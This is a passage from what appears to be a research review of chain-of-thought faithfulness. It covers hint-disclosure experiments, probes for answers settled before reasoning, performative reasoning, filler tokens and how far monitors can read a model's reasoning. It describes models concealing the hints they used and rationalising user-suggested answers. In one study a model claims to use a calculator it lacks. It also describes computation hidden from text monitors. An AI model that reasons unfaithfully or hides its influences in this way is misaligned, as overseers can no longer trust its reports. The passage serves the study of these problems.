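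DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his criteria for disclosure were broader. The criteria alone can make a large difference. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When he instead searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9% on the same texts. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

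Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. A model that changes its answer for another reason has three other options, and one of them is the target. If it picks the target, it would count as having hidden its use of the hint, even though it didn't use it.

The meaning of a disclosure rate also depends on which answers it covers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed hints designed to invite agreement with the user 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time, and treats this as a sign of hidden influence. Both figures appear to be shares of all answers, so the models could have acknowledged nearly every hint they followed, or mostly hints they rejected.

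Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a chain may be accurate but incomplete. To test this, they sampled many chains per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains per question from the small model Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned the professor hint almost 90% of the time. For hints in metadata or visual markings, sampling more chains hardly raised this rate for the small models. Incompleteness may therefore explain some omissions, but someone monitoring a model in use normally sees only one chain, which may leave out the hint.

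### A goal that the reasoning doesn't mention

A chain of thought that leads to the answer suggested by a hint, without mentioning the hint, is also evidence of an internal plan. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must represent the suggested answer before it writes the chain, which is forward planning. If that answer then shapes the steps that lead to it, this is backward planning.

Suppose the correct answer to a biology question is B, but the prompt says that a professor favours D. The model writes four sentences that each make D look better, then concludes that the answer is D. It mentions neither the professor nor any intention to defend D, so whatever turned the argument towards D must have done so through the model's activations. If the model had begun with "The professor says D, so I need reasons for D", it would have externalised the plan by stating its goal in the text.

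A switch to D is not enough to show this. The model could write neutral reasoning and choose D only at the end, in which case the goal wouldn't have shaped any of the steps. The model also doesn't need to commit to D in advance, because the hint stays in the prompt, like the rhyme word in a couplet, and the model can attend to it at each sentence and favour D slightly more each time.

Zaman and Srivastava ran an experiment that helps to distinguish these cases. They took the chain that a model had written with the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became:

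$$\text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the chain the model wrote for it, $c_h$ is the chain it wrote with the hint, and $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer. The result is called the natural indirect effect because it measures only the part of the hint's influence that passes through the text. The regeneration test uses similar logic, since it requires the second line of a couplet to lead to the rhyme without the first line.

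For the professor hint, the indirect effect through the chain was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains supposedly didn't mention the professor. The written steps therefore helped to produce the answer rather than merely justifying it. The hint often also had a direct effect of similar size.

There are two reasons for caution. The language model that checked the chains caught only 31% of mentions of the hint, so some chains may still have named the professor. Some chains also state their answer, and "so the answer is D" would make D more likely regardless of the argument before it. Removing such statements before the swap would show how much the argument itself contributes.

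### Real, invented and backward calculation

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the hidden goal in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built attribution graphs for three chains of thought that read like ordinary calculations and found a different process behind each.

In one problem, the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64. It wrote 0.8, and the graph showed a path from the features for 64 to the square root of 64, which is 8, so the written step matched the computation.

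Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. The model wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing, but they can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For instance, the model might be more likely to output digits that are common in cosines.

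In the third case, the model had to calculate the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the user's answer. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing by 5, which led to 4 / 5 = 0.8. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it.

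The written reasoning doesn't show that the model chose 0.8 to make the multiplication come out at 4. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 is close, and a reader who checked the multiplication would find it correct.

To check this explanation, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the graph. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same in the square root problem, the model sometimes expressed doubt, but it always calculated the root correctly and gave the right answer.

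Here an internal goal shapes the written steps. The suggested answer determines both the conclusion and an earlier number that leads to it, and the suppression tests link that number to specific features. But the user supplies the goal, so the experiment doesn't show the model choosing one. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear idea of what they might find.

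The case also shows a limit of the editing tests, which can show whether the text influences the answer but not whether a goal influenced the text. Suppose a researcher changes 0.8 to 0.6. If the model then multiplies by 5 and answers 3, the error test shows that it follows its written steps. But the model had derived 0.8 from the target answer, so the original text was both a product of that answer and a cause of the model giving it. To test the goal's influence, researchers have to change the goal, as they do when they vary the hint.

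### Tasks that can't be done without writing

Written steps are less likely to be for show when the model can't solve the problem without them. Liu and colleagues chose their three kinds of puzzle for this reason. In one, the model counts the swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 18% of these without written reasoning and all of them with it. On the other two kinds, written reasoning raised its solve rate from 15% to 93% and from 18% to 92.5%. Similarly, models trained to write down the steps solved much deeper star graphs.

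In such cases the model must do part of its reasoning in the text, but not necessarily in a form that people can read. The encoded and internalised models can answer correctly after writing text that is in code or about something else. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train these models without losing accuracy, which suggests that readable steps are the easier solution, at least for a model of this size.

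A problem's difficulty protects against unfaithful written reasoning only when writing out steps lets the model solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute the cosine with or without written steps, so it guessed or used the user's answer. A hint can also make a hard question easy by giving the model a conclusion it couldn't have reached alone.

The set of tasks that require written reasoning also shrinks as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models reason better without a chain of thought when their underlying network predicts text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, substantially less well than that of earlier models, according to Infobae's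 *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). A puzzle that one model can solve only in writing may be easy for its successor to solve silently, so researchers have to remeasure accuracy without written reasoning for each new model.

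## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

In the hint experiments, the user supplies the answer that the model then argues for. A model can also reach an answer by itself before it writes any reasoning. If the final answer is already fixed in the activations at that point, it is a pre-committed answer, and the chain of thought can't have produced it, even if the text reads like a search for the answer.

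Five studies from 2026 looked in open models for answers settled before the reasoning is written. They found that a model's final answer is often readable long before the text states it, at least on easier questions. This doesn't show that the model has settled on that answer, which may still change as the reasoning continues.

### At the colon

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (March 2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso recorded models' activations just before the reasoning starts, at the final colon of prompts ending with "Let's think step by step:". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of question with two possible answers. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a statement follows from clues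 about the order of three objects.

The probe is a difference of averages, like the steering vectors of Maar and colleagues, here between training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no":

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question scores high if its activation at the colon points in a similar direction to $w$. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also shuffled which answer was A and which B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

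The table gives the range across the five models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct responses per model and task, in which the researchers either replaced the reasoning with "..." or edited it slightly to imply the wrong answer.

| Task | AUC at the colon | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
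| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probe does worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of those questions right without reasoning and 90% with it.

The questions themselves make the near-perfect scores less surprising. In one, a man talks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that has detected the mismatch has more or less answered the question, and the probe may be detecting that mismatch. Cox and colleagues accept a similar interpretation. When they converted their directions into tokens, general words such as "impossible" appeared more often than answer labels. They propose that the probe detects a concept that determines the answer in context, and that this concept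 can reasonably be called the pre-committed answer.

### What a model could say and what it had decided

Cox and colleagues treat the low rates in the third column as direct evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning, but the model may instead have worked out the answer after the dots, when the prompt required one. Results on the logic questions suggest this. Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer to any of the 50 questions when the researchers removed its reasoning, yet the AUC at the colon was only 0.69. If the answer had been fixed at the colon, the probe should have done better, unless the answer was there in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

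Removing the reasoning therefore shows that the model could answer without it, but not that the model had decided on its answer beforehand. The same applies whenever researchers interrupt a model and force it to answer at once.

The tests with misleading reasoning show how fixed the models' early answers are. On anachronisms, the AUC for Qwen 2.5 7B rounds to 1.000, and removing the reasoning changed only 6% of its answers, but misleading reasoning changed 78%. The answer was readable in advance and the model didn't need the text to reach it, yet text that contradicted the answer usually changed it. "Pre-committed" is a strong word for such an answer, and Cox and colleagues say it can be overridden.

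### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered with it at the layer where the probe worked best. They added a multiple of $w$ at every token after the prompt, positive to push the model towards "yes" and negative towards "no". As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $w$, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two answers will change its answer about half the time.

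The random pushes levelled off at around 50%. Pushes along $w$ changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task. The margin was widest for the two largest models because the random pushes had less effect on them, not because the probe directions were unusually effective.

Some of the steered reasoning contains made-up facts that support the new answer. Asked whether a sporting claim was plausible, one model normally gave a true premise and the right answer. When steered, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite conclusion. In other cases the reasoning stays correct but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, Gemma 2 2B repeated this and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

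Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises show intact reasoning used to support a chosen answer, and that non-sequiturs show the model reaching its answer by a route that bypasses the text. They had another model sort the traces. In a sample of 200, it found 47 with only false premises, 40 with only a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both. The group with both grew as the steering got stronger, which suggests that the steering often just damaged the reasoning.

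The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer. In the limes example, steering during the final words may have been enough to change "plausible" to "implausible", whatever answer the activations encoded at the colon. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering changed an existing commitment. A stricter test would steer only at the colon. If the answer still changed many tokens later, the colon would be a planning site for it.

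The one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, which developers trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, behaved differently. Its early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering along the same directions hardly changed its answers on any task, including anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text.

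### Deciding whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) reports more success with reasoning models, on a different choice: whether to call a tool. A tool call is a command a model writes to make another program do something, such as look up the weather. Each prompt contained a request and a list of available tools, and the model reasoned before it either called a tool or replied in words. The prompts came from two sets, When2Call and one the researchers assembled from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

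Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Its predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to near-perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. When the two differed, either the model had changed its decision or the first prediction was wrong.

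As in Dong and colleagues' animal task, the probe may be detecting clues in the prompt, such as a mismatch between the request and the tools.

The researchers then steered the models with the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool". The table gives the share of 100 held-out decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Prompts | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
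|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report an overall range of 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so general disruption is not a good explanation.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it writes that the request is about music and not volume, raises the possibility that the user might want the tool anyway, and sets the volume to 100.

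The researchers had two other language models compare the steered and unsteered reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on a label for 58 of the calls that steering induced. In 53, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. Rationalisation was less common when steering prevented a call. The judges classified 18 of 27 such cases as long hesitation and only seven as fluent argument for the new decision.

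The experimental design partly explains this difference. Induced calls start from cases where the model had declined to use a tool, often because none was suitable or information was missing. The model could hardly justify a call in those cases without making something up.

Runs with reasoning switched off give a stronger reason for caution. On When2Call, the share of Qwen3-4B's tool calls that the same steering prevented fell from 49% to 18%, and its success rate at inducing calls fell from 62% to 29%. If the decision had been fixed in advance and the reasoning had no effect on it, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. Steering seems to work partly through the reasoning text, or at least to have a stronger effect when it can act on more tokens.

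Steering can also create a preference that wasn't there. In the "Baby Shark" case, the probe had put the probability of a tool call at 16% before the reasoning began, so the steered model produced reasoning for a choice that the researchers had imposed. A model may or may not treat its own preferences the same way.

### Three readers of the same trace

If an early answer can change, researchers need to follow it through the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways.

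The first method was an attention probe, which reads the activations of every token so far and learns how much weight to give each one. The researchers used it because ordinary linear probes on a single token did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, in which they cut the trace off, told the model to choose an option immediately, and recorded the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the question and the text so far. It had to identify which answer the reasoning model had settled on, or output "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

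On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned over 90% probability to option B from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

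The monitor's instructions may make this gap look more suspicious than it is. They discourage the monitor from solving the question itself, because the aim is to measure what the text reveals about the model's answer. The monitor will therefore answer "N/A" for most of a trace that considers each option fairly before concluding. The gap shows that the text doesn't yet indicate an answer, which can also be true of honest reasoning.

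### The performativity measure

Boppana and colleagues turn this comparison into a number by asking how fast each reader improves as more of the trace becomes available. Let $P(t)$ be the accuracy of the probe after a fraction $t$ of the trace, and $M(t)$ the accuracy of the monitor. The researchers smooth both curves with a quadratic fit, take their slopes in steps of 5% of the trace, and average the difference:

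$$|\Delta\text{Probe}-\Delta\text{Monitor}|$$

If $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the average slope of a curve is its total rise. For a gap that narrows steadily, the measure is therefore

$$[M(1)-M(0)]-[P(1)-P(0)]=[P(0)-M(0)]-[P(1)-M(1)]$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the probe and the monitor at the start minus the gap at the end. The measure is high when the probe starts far ahead and the monitor catches up.

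Suppose, with invented numbers, that on easy questions the probe improves from 0.90 to 0.98 and the monitor from 0.40 to 0.95. The rises are 0.08 and 0.55, so the measure is 0.47. On hard questions, the probe might improve from 0.35 to 0.90 and the monitor from 0.30 to 0.84. The rises are 0.55 and 0.54, so the measure is 0.01. DeepSeek-R1's actual results look much like this.

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
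|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its score on MMLU.

The measure also misses one kind of concealment. If the monitor stayed 30 points behind the probe from beginning to end, both would improve at the same rate and the score would be zero, even though information in the activations was missing from the text throughout. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.012 on hard questions therefore shows that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate, but not that they were equally accurate.

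The size of the model matters as well as the question, as it did in the tests by Lanham and colleagues. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

### Doubts, checks and changes of mind

Some early answers are provisional. On another MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the text turned to the differences between the two versions, and the model and the probe both switched to another answer. Anyone who stopped the trace at step 30 would probably have concluded that the answer was settled.

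To test whether such moments are generally real, Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe stayed above 90% from start to finish. These responses had 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, against 0.045 in the rest. The model expresses doubt less often when it is confident, so the doubts are at least partly real. The comparison is slightly biased, though, because the probe would drop below 90% in any response where the model really changed its mind, which would put that response in the second group.

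Written reconsideration and jumps in the probe's output did not follow a reliable order within a trace. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump as at other times. This pattern was absent on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written doubt tended to come before the jump. The results also changed with the size of the window. It isn't clear whether the text usually reflects an internal change or helps to cause it.

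The model may also use later steps to check an answer it already has. Boppana and colleagues tested how much the later text contributes by stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and taking the probe's answer. On MMLU this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text after that point therefore made no difference to the result, though the 3% loss in accuracy suggests that some of it did.

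A successful check usually leaves the answer unchanged, as padding does, so a probe that keeps predicting the same answer can't distinguish the two. Researchers could instead take questions where the probe confidently predicts a wrong answer and count how often the rest of the trace corrects it, since padding would correct almost none of these mistakes.

### Step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) compare the model's state with its text after every step, using nine open models and seven sets of questions. They read the state with the logit lens, which uses the model's own final matrix to convert a hidden state from partway through the network into token probabilities. They count the model as committed when the correct answer has a probability above 0.3, and the text as having arrived at the answer when the correct answer has appeared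 anywhere in it. The Belief-CoT Agreement, the share of steps on which these two signals match, averages 61.9%.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B must identify which of five runners had the greatest average speed. After the first step, the correct answer, Evelyn, has a probability of 0.97. The model then writes ten more steps, correctly calculating the runners' speeds, and concludes that it was Evelyn. Over those ten steps, the probability of Evelyn never moves by more than 0.03.

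The model counts as committed on all 11 steps. If the name "Evelyn" first appeared in the text at the last step, the two signals would match on one step out of 11, or 9%. But if the model works out every runner's speed in the text, Evelyn's name will probably appear before the model concludes that she is the fastest. If her name appeared at step 6, the rule would count the answer as present from there, and the agreement would rise to 6 out of 11, or 55%. The same reasoning could get either score, depending on the order in which the model lists the runners.

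The early 0.97 for "Evelyn" is also ambiguous, because the logit lens shows only which token a hidden state would promote next. The model may have picked the winner, or it may be about to write her name for some other reason.

Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of all mismatches as "confabulated" steps, meaning that the model keeps reasoning after its answer has settled. Their criterion is looser than that description, because it requires a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the answer's probability, but not a high probability. A step also qualifies if the text has already named the answer while its probability stays near zero. In Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses the probabilities, all 5,880 mismatches fell into this category, which shows that a flat probability can easily be mistaken for a settled answer. Excluding that model lowers the overall figure only to 56.5%.

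They checked 1,704 of these steps more closely. The probability was above 0.8 in about two-thirds of them, and the answer never changed. The high probabilities support their interpretation, but the lack of changed answers was close to guaranteed, because the researchers had selected steps where the probability barely moved.

Their interventions are better evidence. They cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer, then did the same at a neighbouring step. Across 2,088 responses, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher when they cut at the confabulated step. The difference was 8 points on a set of logical deductions and about zero on GPQA-Diamond and on MATH-500, which includes the question about the runners. In a second test, they replaced one step with text from an unrelated trace. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at confabulated steps and by about 2 points elsewhere.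 On some easier tasks, confabulated steps matter slightly less than other steps, but these averages can't show that the ten steps about the runners contributed nothing.

One set of questions, ProsQA, doesn't fit the idea of early commitment well. It requires models to find a route through a graph of made-up facts. Models hardly ever answered correctly without written reasoning and were right more than 94% of the time with it. Yet ProsQA also had some of the lowest agreement scores, which Li and colleagues attribute to models settling on answers long before the text reaches them. A model that had the answer at the first step should have been able to give it when asked directly. Either the direct test underestimates the models, or the logit lens is detecting a word that is prominent for another reason, such as its appearance in the question.

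### How far ahead the reasoning is planned

The studies so far look for a planned answer. A model might also plan its reasoning, so that its activations at the start contain the steps it will write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) looked for both. This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who ran the star-graph tests. They call how far ahead a model plans in its own chain of thought its latent planning horizon, and they found it to be short.

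They used 12 tasks and two models. One was Qwen3-32B. The other was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks themselves, so that its reasoning would be as direct and predictable as possible. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes a single hidden state $H$ and transforms it:

$$\tilde{H}=\text{GeLU}\big((H+e_\delta)A\big)B$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, and $B$ expands the result to the state's original size. The vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. The model's own final matrix then turns $\tilde{H}$ into token probabilities. Other versions of the probe predicted the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

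The clearest result comes from Parity, where the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model goes through the sequence one digit at a time, and the researchers used a probe to predict its final answer after each one. With one digit still to count, the probe for the specially trained model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, but the answer became readable only when the written count was complete. The models also scored near chance on Parity when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which supports the probe's result.

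On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, the probe could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. On almost every task, this early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond without reasoning, which was usually less accurate than its answer after reasoning. The gap between the probe's prediction and the answer without reasoning may exist only because the probe is imperfect. But it also fits with the model doing some new computation when forced to answer, rather than just reporting a decision it has already made.

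The reasoning steps were harder to predict. For the specially trained model, the next two tokens were among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens, up to the eighth, the furthest tested. The length of the reasoning was also mostly unpredictable, except in the parity task, where it depends on the number of digits in the prompt. Predictions were much worse in a task that asks whether two points lie on the same cycle, where the length depends on the distance between the points, which isn't immediately apparent from the prompt. This supports the suspicion that the probes of Dong and colleagues predicted response lengths partly from the prompt.

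These tests could miss some plans. Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time, whereas Boppana and colleagues had to combine many tokens to read DeepSeek-R1's answer. The tests also look for exact words, but a model could plan to consider each option and then compare dates without having chosen any of the sentences. The result is good evidence against a detailed script in the activations, but weaker evidence against a loose outline.

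### A known answer and a known route

The finding that models settle on answers early conflicts much less with the finding that they plan only a short way ahead once having an answer is distinguished from planning the steps that lead to it. A model asked which planet is the largest may have "Jupiter" available immediately without having planned the sentences it will write before saying so. On Parity, the procedure is clear from the start, since the model will go through the digits in order, but the result isn't available until it has done so.

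Xu, Yu and colleagues found both patterns. On tasks such as Parity, where the written steps follow a fixed format, later tokens were easiest to predict, but early predictions of the answer were no better than chance. On MMLU, the answer was partly readable early on, but the coming text soon became unpredictable. Across this and the other studies, early answers are strongest where a model can recall or recognise the solution, as with anachronisms and MMLU, and weaker where it has to derive one, as with logical deduction and GPQA-Diamond.

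An early answer can therefore be useful without being a plan for the reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then had it answer immediately if the probe was already confident. The model skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions. Average accuracy across all the tasks hardly changed.

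An early answer counts as a plan only if it also shapes the steps that lead to it. The false claim about Messi shows that this can happen under steering, but it is harder to see in ordinary traces. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the question about the New World Order, option B was readable from the first step, but the text went through all four options three times. If B had been guiding the text, we would expect a more direct argument for B. The answer seems to have been settled early, while the reasoning was improvised.

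## Intermediate tokens that carry no readable plan

The text that DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering is about the question, whether or not the answer depends on it. Models can also answer more accurately after tokens unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots, or after hidden vectors that never become tokens. These cases fit neither the internal nor the externalised category. The model takes extra steps before answering, as in a chain of thought, but people can't read a plan in those steps, and they may not contain one.

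### How a row of dots can help

A model that has to answer immediately can use only the hidden states at the tokens of the prompt. If 50 dots follow the question, the model can also use the hidden states it computes at those 50 positions. Researchers call such dots filler tokens because they are the same whatever the question is.

Adding filler dots lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but hardly increases the number of steps it can carry out in sequence. Each dot is the same whatever the network computed at the previous one, so it can't carry a result from a high layer back to the first layer, as a token in a chain of thought can.

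Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task to suit this kind of computation. The model reads a list of short strings of digits and decides whether any three of them add up to zero at every digit, ignoring tens:

$$\exists\, i,j,k \text{ (all different)}:\quad x_i+x_j+x_k=0 \pmod{10}$$

For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10, and so do the second digits. Twelve strings form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add one pair in one layer and check for a third string that completes it in the next. The answer position then only needs to check whether any dot has a match.

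With dots, a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters answered every test question correctly on lists of 12 strings. Without them, its accuracy was 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps.

It was hard to train the model to use the dots. Half of the training examples had the pairwise sums written out where the other half had dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. Training on written reasoning in which each step depended on the one before didn't help either, because the model processes the dots in parallel and can't spread such steps across them. Large models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary question sets.

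The dots contain hidden reasoning but no plan. A dot's hidden state holds a partial result, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. The answer is a single word, and the model writes no text that builds up to it.

### Filler tokens in current models

More recent models can benefit from filler without special training, as in Greenblatt's tests on multi-step questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy without and with this filler for six of the models.

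| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's answers themselves, which they warn may have biased the sample. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also reports gains, of up to 12 percentage points on exam and science questions, mostly in smaller models.

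A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model worked on the question at the filler positions. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still did better with filler when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to anything before it. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing the positions of later tokens or shifting the model's attention. Filler can also lower scores through effects unrelated to reasoning. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell to near zero, and the model also stopped giving short answers.

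### What the dots contain

Researchers have to examine the activations to find out what happens at these positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) does this for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). In another, it has to solve a chain of equations with random numbers, so it can't recall any of the values. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

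The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. In the atomic number task, the first number was usually readable at early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

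When the model solved the equations with written steps, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. This fits the idea that filler adds parallel computation, though the comparison is visual and covers a single task.

A logit lens can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Brauer and colleagues also ran a form of activation patching. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" that added the same number to different facts. While the model answered one question, they replaced the cached keys and values at the dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the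 time.

The low rate of complete swaps is unsurprising, because the original question was still in the context and the model could attend to it directly. In the next test, which used sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the dots. Replacing the other 41 positions had little effect. The model therefore uses the numbers roughly where the logit lens finds them.

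A reader of the output sees only dots, but someone with access to the activations can recover much of the reasoning. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 most prominent tokens from the filler positions for each question and gave them to other language models, without the question or the answer. The best one named the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the cases where the original model had answered correctly. On the sums of two facts, it relied heavily on context words such as element names. Its success rate fell from 82% to 36% when the list for DeepSeek V3 contained only numbers.

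In these tasks, a single word or number can name each intermediate value. The researchers expect something like a goal to be harder to read, and the method would miss any concept whose vocabulary never appears. The method has therefore shown that hidden calculations can be readable, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that hidden plans are readable too.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

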